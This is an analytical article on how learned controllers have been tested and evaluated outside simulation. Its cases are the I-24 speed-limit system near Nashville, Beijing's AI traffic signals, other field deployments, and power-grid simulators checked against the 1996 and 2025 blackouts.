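Only a live deployment shows how drivers, equipment and operators respond to a learned controller over months. The speed-limit system on Interstate 24 (I-24) near Nashville is probably the best-documented deployment on any road, because its developers have published the training set-up, the safety guards and the code. Its policy, trained in a simulator, has controlled the motorway's signs since March 2024. It warns drivers of queues sooner than the hand-written rules it replaced. Nobody yet knows whether it prevents more crashes than those rules did, despite a published figure of 26 per cent.

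### How the I-24 policy learned

A variable speed limit works mainly as a warning. When traffic ahead slows, overhead signs reduce the limit in steps so that drivers reach the queue at a lower speed. The I-24 signs hang on 67 gantries, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, spaced about half a mile apart. They cover 17 miles of road that carries about 160,000 vehicles a day.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each gantry is a separate agent but all the agents share one policy. Every 30 seconds, each agent receives five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor) at its own sensor, the same two readings from the next agent upstream, and the speed limit that the next gantry downstream has just chosen. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The agents choose in order,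 starting at the downstream end, so a low limit at a queue can spread back towards the drivers approaching it.

The reward has three parts, which penalise high limits in congested traffic, favour a smooth series of reductions before a queue, and favour high limits when the road is clear.

Training took place in TransModeler, a commercial microscopic simulator, on a seven-mile stretch of I-24 with four lanes and eight gantries. A busy slip road joined at the downstream end. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived from upstream and a queue formed. In the second hour, the flow fell by half and the queue cleared. The researchers assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, though each one who does also slows the drivers stuck behind.

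They then tested the policy in a simulation of the full westbound road, with 34 gantries and three combinations of bottlenecks and driver compliance. The policy kept traffic moving better than the rules first installed on I-24, and speeds varied less. The team published these results in 2023, before the policy controlled any real signs, so they can be read as a rough forecast.

The policy ran open-loop on live sensor data from January 2024, and the developers adjusted the safety guards until they were satisfied with its behaviour. The policy took control of all 67 gantries on 8 March.

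### What the safety guards do

The first restriction is a mask on the speed limits the policy can choose. A US federal manual allows the limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next when the signs warn of slowing traffic. If the next gantry downstream shows 40 mph, the mask allows only 30, 40 or 50 mph. The reward already discouraged larger drops but didn't rule them out.

Three guards then correct what the policy has chosen:

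- Speed matching keeps the limit close to the actual speed of traffic, because the operators want limits they can explain to drivers. When the policy picks 30, the guard substitutes the traffic speed rounded up to the next multiple of ten, up to 10 mph above the limit downstream. When the policy picks 70 in dense traffic, the guard also substitutes the rounded speed. With traffic moving at 43 mph, for example, a choice of 70 becomes 50.
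- The maximum-limit guard lowers any limit that exceeds the legal maximum at that gantry. Most gantries allow 70 mph, but roughly one in six has a lower maximum, such as 65 or 55.
- The "debounce" guard stops a single gantry from showing a higher limit than both of its neighbours, as in 30, 60, 50.

The two papers on the system correct the last case differently. The formula in the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues replaces the 60 with the lower neighbouring limit, 30, while the formula in the 2025 paper replaces it with the higher one, 50. Both formulas remove the bounce, but the limits shown to drivers would differ by 20 mph. The developers may have changed the rule, or one formula may be a misprint.

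The 2025 paper covers 34 million decisions over six months and gives the share that each part of the system determined:

| Gantries and hours | Policy | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All westbound, all day | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Westbound with standard 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
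| Eastbound with standard 70 mph maximum, all day | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Westbound with standard maximum, peak | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound with standard maximum, peak | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 98%" applies only to gantries with the standard maximum. Over all gantries the policy's share was 81 to 87 per cent, because the developers had trained it as if every gantry had the same maximum. On an empty road at night it outputs 70 everywhere, and the guard has to correct it wherever the legal maximum is 55. These corrections are harmless, but they result from that simplification in the simulator.

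The peak-hour rows are more informative, because at three in the morning 70 mph is nearly always right and almost any rule would produce it. In the eastbound peak, when the choice of limit matters, the guards changed more than one decision in eight. In the table, decisions also count as the policy's even when the mask had already removed the policy's first choice. A limit that passes the guards is permissible but may still be a poor choice.

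### The distance between simulated and real observations

The 2024 paper also measured how much simulated traffic differed from real traffic. The researchers drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak on each of ten real days, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between every pair of these sets. This distance is the smallest average amount by which the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. If two sets of speeds matched except that every simulated speed was 5 mph too high, the distance would be 5 mph.

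A colour map of the results shows that the simulation runs were very close to one another, that the real days differed more among themselves, and that the largest distances were between simulated and real sets. Ten runs with different random seeds therefore covered much less variety than ten ordinary mornings.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust to this mismatch, since it still made a large share of the decisions on the road. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the share only shows that the policy's limits usually satisfied the guards. The distance covers only what the policy observes, not how drivers respond to a new limit, and there is no established value above which a policy becomes unsafe to transfer. The distance also doesn't separately show other differences, such as sensors reporting once a minute in the training simulation but every 30 seconds on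 the road.

### Earlier and more accurate warnings

The strongest results come from comparing the policy directly with the old rules. The researchers identified 546 unexpected slowdowns caused by crashes and other incidents between January and June 2024. On average, the policy lowered a speed limit less than a minute after a slowdown began, while the old rules took 2.15 minutes. Reports took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic management centre's database. Some of the centre's staff now treat an unusual speed limit as a sign that something has happened.

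To measure accuracy, the team used a network of 276 cameras that tracks individual vehicles along 4.2 miles of the road. They used these data to reconstruct the journeys of virtual vehicles during the morning peak on 15 weekdays in June 2024. If a vehicle's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have been showing 30 when the vehicle passed it. The policy gave this warning in 88.6 per cent of cases and the old rules in 74.4 per cent, so missed warnings fell by more than half. The false warning rate was almost the same, at 1.6 per cent for the policy and 1.7 per cent for the old rules.

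The old rules ran open-loop during this test, on traffic that the learned policy was influencing. This matters less here than it would at a junction, because the test checked whether each program detected a queue from the same sensor readings, and queues on I-24 form mostly for reasons other than the signs.

The policy's success rate was 98.0 per cent, rather than 88.6 per cent, when the researchers scored it using the same roadside radar that supplies its inputs. The radar readings are averages over time and over all lanes, so they miss short slowdowns. The policy can't react to a slowdown that the radar misses, and an evaluation based on the same radar doesn't count it as a failure. Any operator who judges a controller by the controller's own sensors risks the same mistake. Better input would also help the policy, which scored 94.0 per cent when the researchers gave it the camera data.

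These are real improvements, but they don't show whether the policy's simulated advantage carried over to the field. In simulation, the policy did better on traffic flow and speed variation, whereas the field evaluation compares the two controllers on warnings and response times.

### Where the 26 per cent comes from

The abstract of the 2025 paper states that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent and secondary crashes, which happen as a consequence of an earlier one, by 50 per cent. The underlying data compare the year before the signs went live, on 20 June 2023, with the year after. The totals here are the sums of the first two rows:

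| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the signs showed a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While the signs showed the maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

None of these changes is 26 per cent, and the paper doesn't derive the figure. It is probably the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. The reasoning would be that crashes rose by 12 per cent when the signs showed no warning, so without the signs they would have risen by as much in slow traffic. On that assumption, the expected number in slow traffic was 18.4 × 26.5/23.6 = 20.7 a month, and the actual 15.8 is 24 per cent lower. But the paper offers no evidence that crashes in slow and free-flowing traffic would have followed the same trend without the signs.

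Another problem is that the researchers sorted the crashes differently in each year. No signs were running in the earlier year, so they fed old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when it would have lowered the limit. For the later year they used the actual logs. If the two methods classify some crashes differently, those crashes move from one row to the other. The total hardly changed, and moving about three crashes a month from the first row to the second would produce the whole pattern even if the signs prevented no crashes.

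Traffic grew by 6.6 per cent between the two years, so a flat total means about 5 per cent fewer crashes per vehicle, which could be due to chance. Even the 14 per cent fall in the first row, from about 221 crashes to 190, is uncertain. If crashes happen independently, those counts are compatible with anything from a 29 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. The fall in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is too large to be due to chance alone.

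These results compare a road with a speed-limit system to the same road without one, so they are not evidence about the learned policy in particular. During the "after" year, the old rules ran the signs for more than eight months and the learned policy for less than four. Zhang and colleagues say they combined the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects, and they call the results preliminary.

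### Two later evaluations that disagree

Two later evaluations cover longer periods. One is the Tennessee Department of Transportation's final report on the project, which the U.S. Department of Transportation summarises in *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). The other is Gu and Han's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025), whose results appear in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026).

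| Change after the signs went live | State's final report | Gu and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | −7% (primary crashes) | −18.1% |
| Rear-end crashes | −10% | −14.0% |
| Secondary crashes | −50% | −13.8% |
| Average travel time | Negligible change | +6% eastbound, +25% westbound |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $4.98 | $1.13 |

Both evaluations found fewer crashes, which makes some benefit from the system more plausible, but they disagree about its size and about nearly everything else. The state's 50 per cent reduction in secondary crashes, from 7.2 a month to 3.6, repeats the earlier figure and so doesn't confirm it. The federal summary of the state's report uses the 14 per cent figure in its headline and omits the 26 per cent figure.

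Part of the disagreement over money comes from accounting. The state spread the benefits over 15 years with a discount rate of 3.1 per cent, while Gu and Han's evaluation used ten years and 7 per cent. The state also counted reduced delay as a benefit, which is hard to reconcile with Gu and Han's finding that the westbound journey had lengthened from 26 minutes to 32.5. The federal summary of the state's report lists an 11 per cent fall in fatal collisions, from nine a year to eight.

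### What a before-and-after comparison mixes together

A before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of a new system from those of other changes that happened at the same time. On I-24, the project also added lane-control signs, message signs, cameras and radar, and improved the traffic signals on nearby roads. Other work on the corridor lengthened some slip roads. Any of these changes might have prevented crashes or shifted traffic.

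Staff also detected 16 per cent more incidents a year after the deployment (9,494 compared with 8,200), according to the state's evaluation. They may therefore have recorded more minor crashes, in which case the true fall in crashes would be larger than the recorded one. Better records could also change how many crashes staff link to an earlier crash and class as secondary.

A comparison road would show how crashes changed where nobody installed new signs. Zhang and colleagues mention that crash rates rose on other corridors nearby but give no figures. Even with a comparison road, the study would isolate only the effect of the speed-limit system as a whole, not that of the learned controller. Similar systems have reduced crashes elsewhere. The 2024 paper cites a Belgian study that found 18 per cent fewer injury crashes after variable limits came in, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's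 *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22 per cent fall in the rate of fatal and injury crashes in Virginia. One would therefore expect crashes on I-24 to fall under any competent set of rules.

Alternating the learned policy with the old rules, perhaps by day or by week, on the same road with the same signs would isolate the policy's effect. This would be technically easy, since the two programs have already run side by side. But crashes are rare. With about 18 relevant crashes a month, the trial would need between six and seven years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 14 per cent difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The difference between two sets of warning rules is probably smaller than that and would take even longer to detect. Warnings occur thousands of times a week, which is a good reason to measure them.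 However, measuring warnings doesn't show how many crashes each additional one prevents, which depends on whether drivers slow down. Gu and Han's evaluation listed driver compliance among its measures, but the federal summary gives no figure for it.

*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (August 2026), a model-based study of 5.6 km of the same road on eight congested days, estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay, or 58.5 per cent, with the share ranging from 17 to 89 per cent by day. This forecast can now be tested, but the present controller could not attempt most of the reduction. Reducing delay may require holding traffic back before it reaches a bottleneck, with limits well below its current speed, and the speed-matching guard exists partly to prevent such limits.

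### Beijing's AI traffic signals

During 2026 Beijing announced AI signal control in several districts, with larger improvements than those on I-24 and far less detail about the methods.

| District | Junctions | What the system does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongzhou | More than 400 | Adjusts timings from camera data, one junction at a time when traffic is light and across whole areas at the peak | Average speed up 15.6%, travel time on main roads down 32.5% |
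| Haidian | 19 | A large AI model generates timing plans | At 13 of the junctions, speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% |
| Chaoyang | 62 | Five AI agents divide up diagnosis, planning, control and other tasks | Delay at main junctions down 15% or more on average, stops on main roads down 25.2% |
| Chaoyang and Fengtai | Nearly 100 | Amap, a navigation company, recommends timings to the traffic police | Average stopped time down 19.4%, "traffic efficiency" up 19% |

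The Tongzhou results come from *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations case study that doesn't give the number of junctions or the dates of the periods it compares. Its 32.5 per cent cut in travel time and 15.6 per cent rise in speed must describe different roads, because cutting travel time by that much over a fixed distance means a 48 per cent rise in speed. The count of 400 junctions comes from *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (人民網日本語版, 2026), an overview in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online.

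In Beijing's Haidian district, the model analyses traffic volumes and queues and can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds, according to 北京日报 (Beijing Daily)'s *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The system lengthens a green light at a congested junction by 1 to 15 seconds. *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (Gong, 2026) names ZKBRAIN as the company responsible. In July, 京报网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) called this the city's first use of a large AI model to control signals. Officials call the system a "digital twin", which they describe as a live reconstruction of the vehicles and pedestrians that the cameras detect. They don't describe using it to forecast how a timing plan would perform.

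The technology company Qianfang built the Chaoyang system, which 北京日报 covered in *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). On a round trip along Chaoyang Road outside the peak, past 58 signals, a driver now stops seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19, a cut of about 60 per cent. In the monitoring data, stops on main roads fell by 25.2 per cent. The 60 per cent figure describes one road when it is quiet, which is when coordinated green lights help most. Qianfang introduced the system from June and the newspaper published the figures in late August, so if the earlier measurements date from the spring, the school holidays may account for part of the improvement. One of the system's five agents evaluates results, and if the published figures come from that agent, they carry the same risk as the radar-based scores on I-24.

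Amap's system estimates traffic from the phones of people who use its navigation app, then sends proposed signal timings to the traffic police, who decide whether to apply them. The company gives the example of a junction with a 100-second cycle, where the greens change from 50 seconds each to 80 and 20 when four-fifths of the traffic comes from one direction, a split that a one-line formula would also produce. The launch coverage in 北京日报's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026) highlights two junctions where average stopped time fell by 23.3 and 28.9 per cent. These are presumably among the best results from the hundred or so junctions, and picking the best results exaggerates the benefit, just as picking the best of many simulated policies does. At the second junction, the change was an extra phase for southbound traffic, which a traffic engineer might have added without any AI.

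None of these accounts mentions a comparison group or a simulated forecast published before the launch. None mentions reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether any of the four is a learned controller. The improvements may be real, because many of the junctions previously ran on fixed timings, and replacing those with almost any system that responds to traffic should reduce waiting. But the figures can't show whether AI did better than an ordinary actuated signal would have, or whether any simulator was accurate.

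Reports also contain little about what happens when the Beijing systems fail. *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary in another city newspaper, 新京报, points out that the Chaoyang system depends on sensors and network connections. It calls for a plan for people to take over and quickly restore conventional control when equipment breaks down or the weather is extreme.

### Cars, grids, plasma and cooling

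Learned controllers have also left the simulator in other fields, and the quality of the forecasts made beforehand varies widely.

In November 2022, before the speed-limit signs went live, a consortium of universities and companies put 100 cars with learned speed control into the morning traffic on the same motorway. The cars drove more smoothly than people do, to damp the stop-and-start waves that travel back through dense traffic. Zhang and colleagues call it the largest field test of automated vehicles for this purpose. The developers avoided much of the simulator calibration by training on recorded journeys from I-24. In the simulation, a controlled car followed a leader whose movements came from a recording. The traffic ahead was therefore realistic but could not respond to the controlled car, which is acceptable for following but less acceptable when other drivers change lanes into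 the gap.

The simulations had predicted fuel savings. In the road data, people driving close behind the controlled cars appeared to use less fuel than those further back, which agrees with the direction of the prediction. However, the team calculated fuel use from vehicle movements with an energy model instead of measuring it, and a few mornings of traffic without a matched control can't confirm the size of a saving.

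*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned voltage controller that researchers installed in the control centre of the regional grid company in Jiangsu, China. Every five minutes, the controller receives a snapshot of the grid and proposes settings that keep voltages within limits and reduce the energy lost in the lines. The published tests used these real snapshots, but a computer model of the grid calculated the effect of each proposed action. The tests therefore resembled an open-loop test with a simulator attached. Any error in the grid model affects both the forecast and the reported result, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

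Plasma control is a much cleaner test. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device, magnetic coils hold a gas of charged particles away from the walls, and the controller must correct the coil voltages thousands of times a second. Degrave, Felici and colleagues reported in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) that they had trained policies entirely in a physics simulator and then run them directly on a tokamak in Lausanne. During training, they varied uncertain physical parameters and penalised the policies for entering conditions the simulator was known to represent badly.

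Each experiment fixed in advance the plasma's target current, position and shape at every moment. Researchers could compare the measured plasma with this target, and in one demonstration the outline was within about a centimetre of it on average. Road traffic has no equivalent target. Drivers can also change their behaviour when they become impatient with a controller, whereas the physics of a plasma stays the same. Each plasma run lasts only a few seconds, and researchers can repeat it the same day. If a run fails, the experiment ends and a protection system shuts the plasma down. These conditions make direct transfer easier to achieve and much easier to check, so the success in Lausanne is weak evidence about whether it would work for traffic.

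In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues trained a controller without a simulator, using operating data from the existing system at two buildings. Such data contain few unusual settings, so the controller also had to learn by trying settings during operation, within limits that the building's engineers set. Because there was no simulated forecast to compare with the outcome, the researchers alternated the learned controller with the conventional one and adjusted for weather and demand. They found energy savings of about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other.

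Those percentages are smaller than most of Beijing's but come from a better comparison, because both controllers ran the same equipment during the same season. Alternating between controllers suits cooling particularly well because energy use, unlike crashes, can be measured every day, and a poor decision usually wastes electricity before it endangers anything, which leaves time for a guard or a person to intervene.

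## Power grid simulations compared with real disturbances

Major blackouts are too rare and too costly for a grid operator to compare two controllers by alternating them and counting blackouts. But engineers can use recordings from each blackout to check whether a simulator given the same events would have predicted the collapse. Researchers train learned grid controllers in fairly simple simulators. The power industry uses more detailed ones for planning, and in 1996 even those showed a stable grid under conditions in which the real one broke apart.

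### How Grid2Op tests a controller

Much of the research on learned grid control uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid. The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions also use it. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a standard benchmark with grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. An agent has to keep a grid running for a month, making a decision every five minutes, or about 8,000 in total.

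Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that join its lines, generators and consumers. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes how power flows through the rest of the grid. This costs almost nothing because it only requires operating a switch remotely. A substation with four lines, two generators and one consumer has 55 usable rearrangements, and a large one can have more than 65,000. The agent can also disconnect or reconnect a line, or pay to change how much the generators produce. The competition version that *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes has 273 actions: 178 rearrange a substation, 40 switch a line, 24 adjust a conventional generator, 30 cut renewable output and one does nothing.

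After each action the simulator solves the power-flow equations. For every node i in the grid,

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σ Vⱼ [Gᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) − Bᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

P is active power, which does useful work. Q is reactive power, which moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment and strongly affects voltage. V is the voltage at a node, and θ is its phase angle. G and B describe the lines. The solver searches for voltages and angles that satisfy all the equations at once, and these determine the flow on every line.

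The simulator then compares each line's flow with its limit and disconnects any line that stays overloaded for three steps in a row. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes the same rule in the 2020 competition, where an adversary also disconnected lines more or less at random. Suppose two parallel lines each have a limit of 100 MW and carry 60 MW, and the adversary disconnects one. The other now carries 120 MW, and the agent has about ten minutes to divert some of it before the simulator disconnects that line too.

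RL2Grid ends the episode when a blackout occurs, which happens when the generators no longer meet total demand or part of the grid is cut off. The competition's scoring penalizes energy losses and changes to generation before a blackout. Afterward, it penalizes all the lost demand at every remaining step, so an early collapse brings a much larger penalty than a late one.

This is stricter than reality because a real grid can split, or disconnect some customers, and keep running. But it is too lenient about overloaded lines. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating and wouldn't leave a line overloaded until it disconnected.

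### Results from 2025 and 2026

The RL2Grid results give the share of the month that a grid survived, so 1 means a full month. These are the best scores for each grid when the agent could choose from 50 rearrangements, the easiest setting:

| Grid | Learning algorithm alone | With a hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, random line failures | 0.06 | 0.29 |
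| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, random line failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

A score of 0.29 corresponds to about eight days. The hand-written rule lets the policy act only when a line is above 95 per cent of its limit. Otherwise, the rule does nothing or, in another version, returns the grid to its original layout. The rule raised one algorithm's score on the smallest grid from 0.07 to 0.86, so the high scores there are due as much to the rule as to learning. On the larger grids, a 48-hour limit on computing time may also have lowered scores. An algorithm designed to respect explicit safety limits often exceeded them, and it performed poorly even with 14 substations.

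*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) develops a more specialised agent by adapting AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. The paper uses the 14-substation grid and sets aside a tenth of its 1,004 month-long scenarios for testing. Like new random seeds in a traffic simulator, these test scenarios can't reveal errors in the simulator itself.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) adds a safety guard and uses a grid with 59 lines, but stops each episode after 200 steps. At five minutes a step, that is less than 17 hours, so even an agent that completes every episode never manages a full day's rise and fall in demand.

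Marchesini and colleagues list several ways the benchmark falls short of a real control room. Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of nodes, and the benchmark's demand data are realistic but synthetic. Operators must also keep the grid able to withstand the loss of any single component (N-1 security). Random failures are a weak test of this requirement, since an agent on a grid with 186 lines may survive a month only because the most damaging failure never occurred.

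### What happens between two steps

The power-flow equations describe a grid that has already settled and have no time variable, so they can't show whether the grid would settle after a disturbance. When a large power station disconnects, the frequency falls and the remaining generators speed up and slow down relative to one another. Their voltage regulators and turbine controls respond, motors in pumps and air conditioners slow down and draw different amounts of power, and protective relays may disconnect more equipment within a fraction of a second.

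Industry planners simulate these effects with differential equations. The simplest, for one generator, is the swing equation:

M d²δ/dt² + D dδ/dt = P(mechanical) − P(electrical)

Here δ is the angle of the rotor relative to the rest of the grid, M is its inertia, and D is the damping, which makes swings die away. In a settled grid both derivatives are zero, which leaves only the balance of power on the right-hand side. A power-flow calculation checks only that balance. If interactions between controls make D negative, the calculation still finds the balanced state, but on the real grid each swing is larger than the last until something disconnects.

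In the 1996 outage, the grid separated 75 seconds after the first generator trip. In Spain in 2025, the blackout came less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation. Both collapses were shorter than a single Grid2Op step, which is five minutes. The learned voltage controller in Jiangsu also acted every five minutes, so it could have acted at most once during either collapse.

### Western North America, 10 August 1996

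*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes a blackout that began on a hot Saturday, when the Pacific Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California. At 15:42 a major line sagged too close to a tree and shut down, and the 1,300 MW it was carrying moved to other lines. Five minutes later two smaller lines failed, and faulty protection began to disconnect thirteen generators at the McNary dam one after another. Power on the lines to California started to swing about once every four seconds, and the swings grew until those lines disconnected. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

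The utilities shared a planning model assembled from each company's own data. When Kosterev and colleagues entered the actual sequence of failures, the simulated grid survived. The swings died away and the voltage held. The simulated direct-current line to Los Angeles carried steady power, but the real line's output had swung. The simulated dip in frequency was only 60 per cent of the recorded one.

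The standard model and the real grid differ most clearly in the damping ratio ζ. Each swing is roughly e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before. In a discussion printed with the paper, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1 per cent, which would shrink each swing to about 60 per cent of the last. Recorders on the real grid measured damping of −2.66 per cent partway through the disturbance and −7.62 per cent near the end, which correspond to swings growing by 18 and 61 per cent each time.

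Kosterev and colleagues needed five changes to reproduce the event:

- They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current line with one that included its four converter stations and their controls.
- They added the automatic system that told three hydroelectric plants to produce more after the first generators failed, which put more strain on the lines.
- They removed the rapid response of large steam turbines to falling frequency, because many real ones take minutes to respond.
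- They represented the actual voltage controls of generators on the lower Columbia River, including one plant where an operator had intervened by hand.
- They replaced a simple formula for customer demand with a mixture that included electric motors.

The corrected model matched the recordings closely:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated frequency and damping |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
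| After the hydroelectric plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before separation | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Kosterev and colleagues changed the model of customer demand last, adding motors because the simulated swings still died away too quickly after the other four changes. They also had good independent reasons to include motors, since air conditioners and irrigation pumps are used heavily on a hot August day. But they had fitted the model to this event, so the match is calibration and is much weaker evidence about the next disturbance than a successful prediction would be.

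The Powertech engineers also reproduced the growing swings, but with a different demand model that left out motors. They concluded that the main problem was poor damping between distant groups of generators, and that adjusting the stabilisers at three plants in southern California would have prevented the collapse. Kosterev and colleagues replied that this demand model ignored what customers were probably using. Their own simulations showed that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented the outage. Both models fitted the same recordings but led to different repairs, so a good fit can be weak evidence that a model is right. This is a practical case of the model discrepancy problem.

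### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the blackout as the first of its kind because it was caused by excessive voltage. Lightly loaded lines contributed to the problem in Spain, whereas failures simulated in Grid2Op usually begin with overloaded lines.

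A high-voltage line produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 megavars (Mvar), the unit of reactive power, and has a reactance of 30 ohms. At 1,000 amperes it absorbs 3 × 1,000² × 30 = 90 Mvar, so it draws 30 Mvar from the grid. At 500 amperes it absorbs only 22.5 Mvar, so it adds 37.5 Mvar to the grid, which raises the voltage unless other equipment absorbs the surplus.

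Most Spanish solar and wind plants could not adjust to the voltage because they operated at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power in constant proportion to their active power. A plant that absorbs 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt absorbs 100 Mvar less when it cuts its output by 500 MW. The cut also reduces the load on the lines, and both effects raise the voltage.

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, Spain's grid began to oscillate. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator's own report, attributes the first large oscillation to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz. Operators reduced exports and connected more lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. In the 20 seconds after 12:32:57, plants producing about 2,000 MW disconnected, mostly in the south-west. Each disconnection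 reduced the absorption of reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, identifies the direct cause as "overlooked interactions" between oscillations and voltage stability. The remedy for the oscillations made the voltage problem worse, so a model that covered only one of the two would not have shown the danger. RL2Grid has a similar gap, because it rewards spare capacity on the lines and the observations it lists for its agents don't include voltage magnitude. An agent could therefore earn a higher reward for unloading lines while the voltage rose towards the level at which real plants disconnect.

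The operator, Red Eléctrica, explains in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that it calculated which plants it needed for voltage control "always assuming" that they all complied with the rules. It says that conventional plants did not absorb the required reactive power on the day of the disturbance. Many SUMO studies similarly assume that drivers obey the law.

The plants' share of the blame is disputed. The official investigation found that some conventional generators did not meet the requirements, but also that the requirements didn't specify how quickly a plant had to respond and that failing to comply had no economic consequence. According to the Energy Institute, Aelec, which represents the Spanish utilities, argued that the operator had not arranged enough voltage control.

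EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, supports part of that criticism. One of two generators that the operator had chosen to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before, and the operator did not schedule a replacement. The number of large voltage-controlling generators online was the lowest of 2025. EPRI adds that the reports it reviewed did not specify which arrangement of lines the operator had studied the day before. If operators connected more lines than the study had assumed, even an accurate simulation would have represented a different grid from the one in operation.

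Missing data make it hard to judge how accurate the models were. Before the collapse, small installations that the operator could not observe reduced their output by nearly 700 MW, which looked to the operator like a rise in demand. Many of the devices that tripped early also lacked high-resolution recordings. EPRI thinks the first plants probably disconnected because the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid rose too fast for transformers to adjust, which caused excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side. A model that left out everything below the 400-kilovolt grid could show every voltage within its limits at that moment.

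*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) reproduces the cascade with differential equations on a standard 39-node test grid. This supports the official explanation by showing that the mechanism can work, but a test grid can't show whether Spain's own planning model would have predicted the event. ENTSO-E's briefing lists modelling as an area for improvement in dealing with oscillations, but doesn't compare simulations made before the blackout with the recordings. The Iberian case is therefore good evidence that planning assumptions failed, but weaker evidence than the 1996 case that the equations failed.

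### Solar plants and NERC's rules

NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, uses the 1996 outages as its first example of why models need validation. More recently, it has become concerned about solar, wind and battery plants. These connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose response to a disturbance depends on software settings.

In June 2022, a fault near Odessa, Texas, led to the loss of 2,555 MW of generation, including 1,711 MW of solar. A similar event had happened in the same area 13 months earlier. NERC's investigations found that the models planners normally use could not represent some of the protective functions that disconnected the solar plants. Those functions can respond within one cycle of the alternating current, a sixtieth of a second, while the usual models average over the cycle. More detailed electromagnetic models can include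 these functions, but they help only if their settings match those of the installed equipment.

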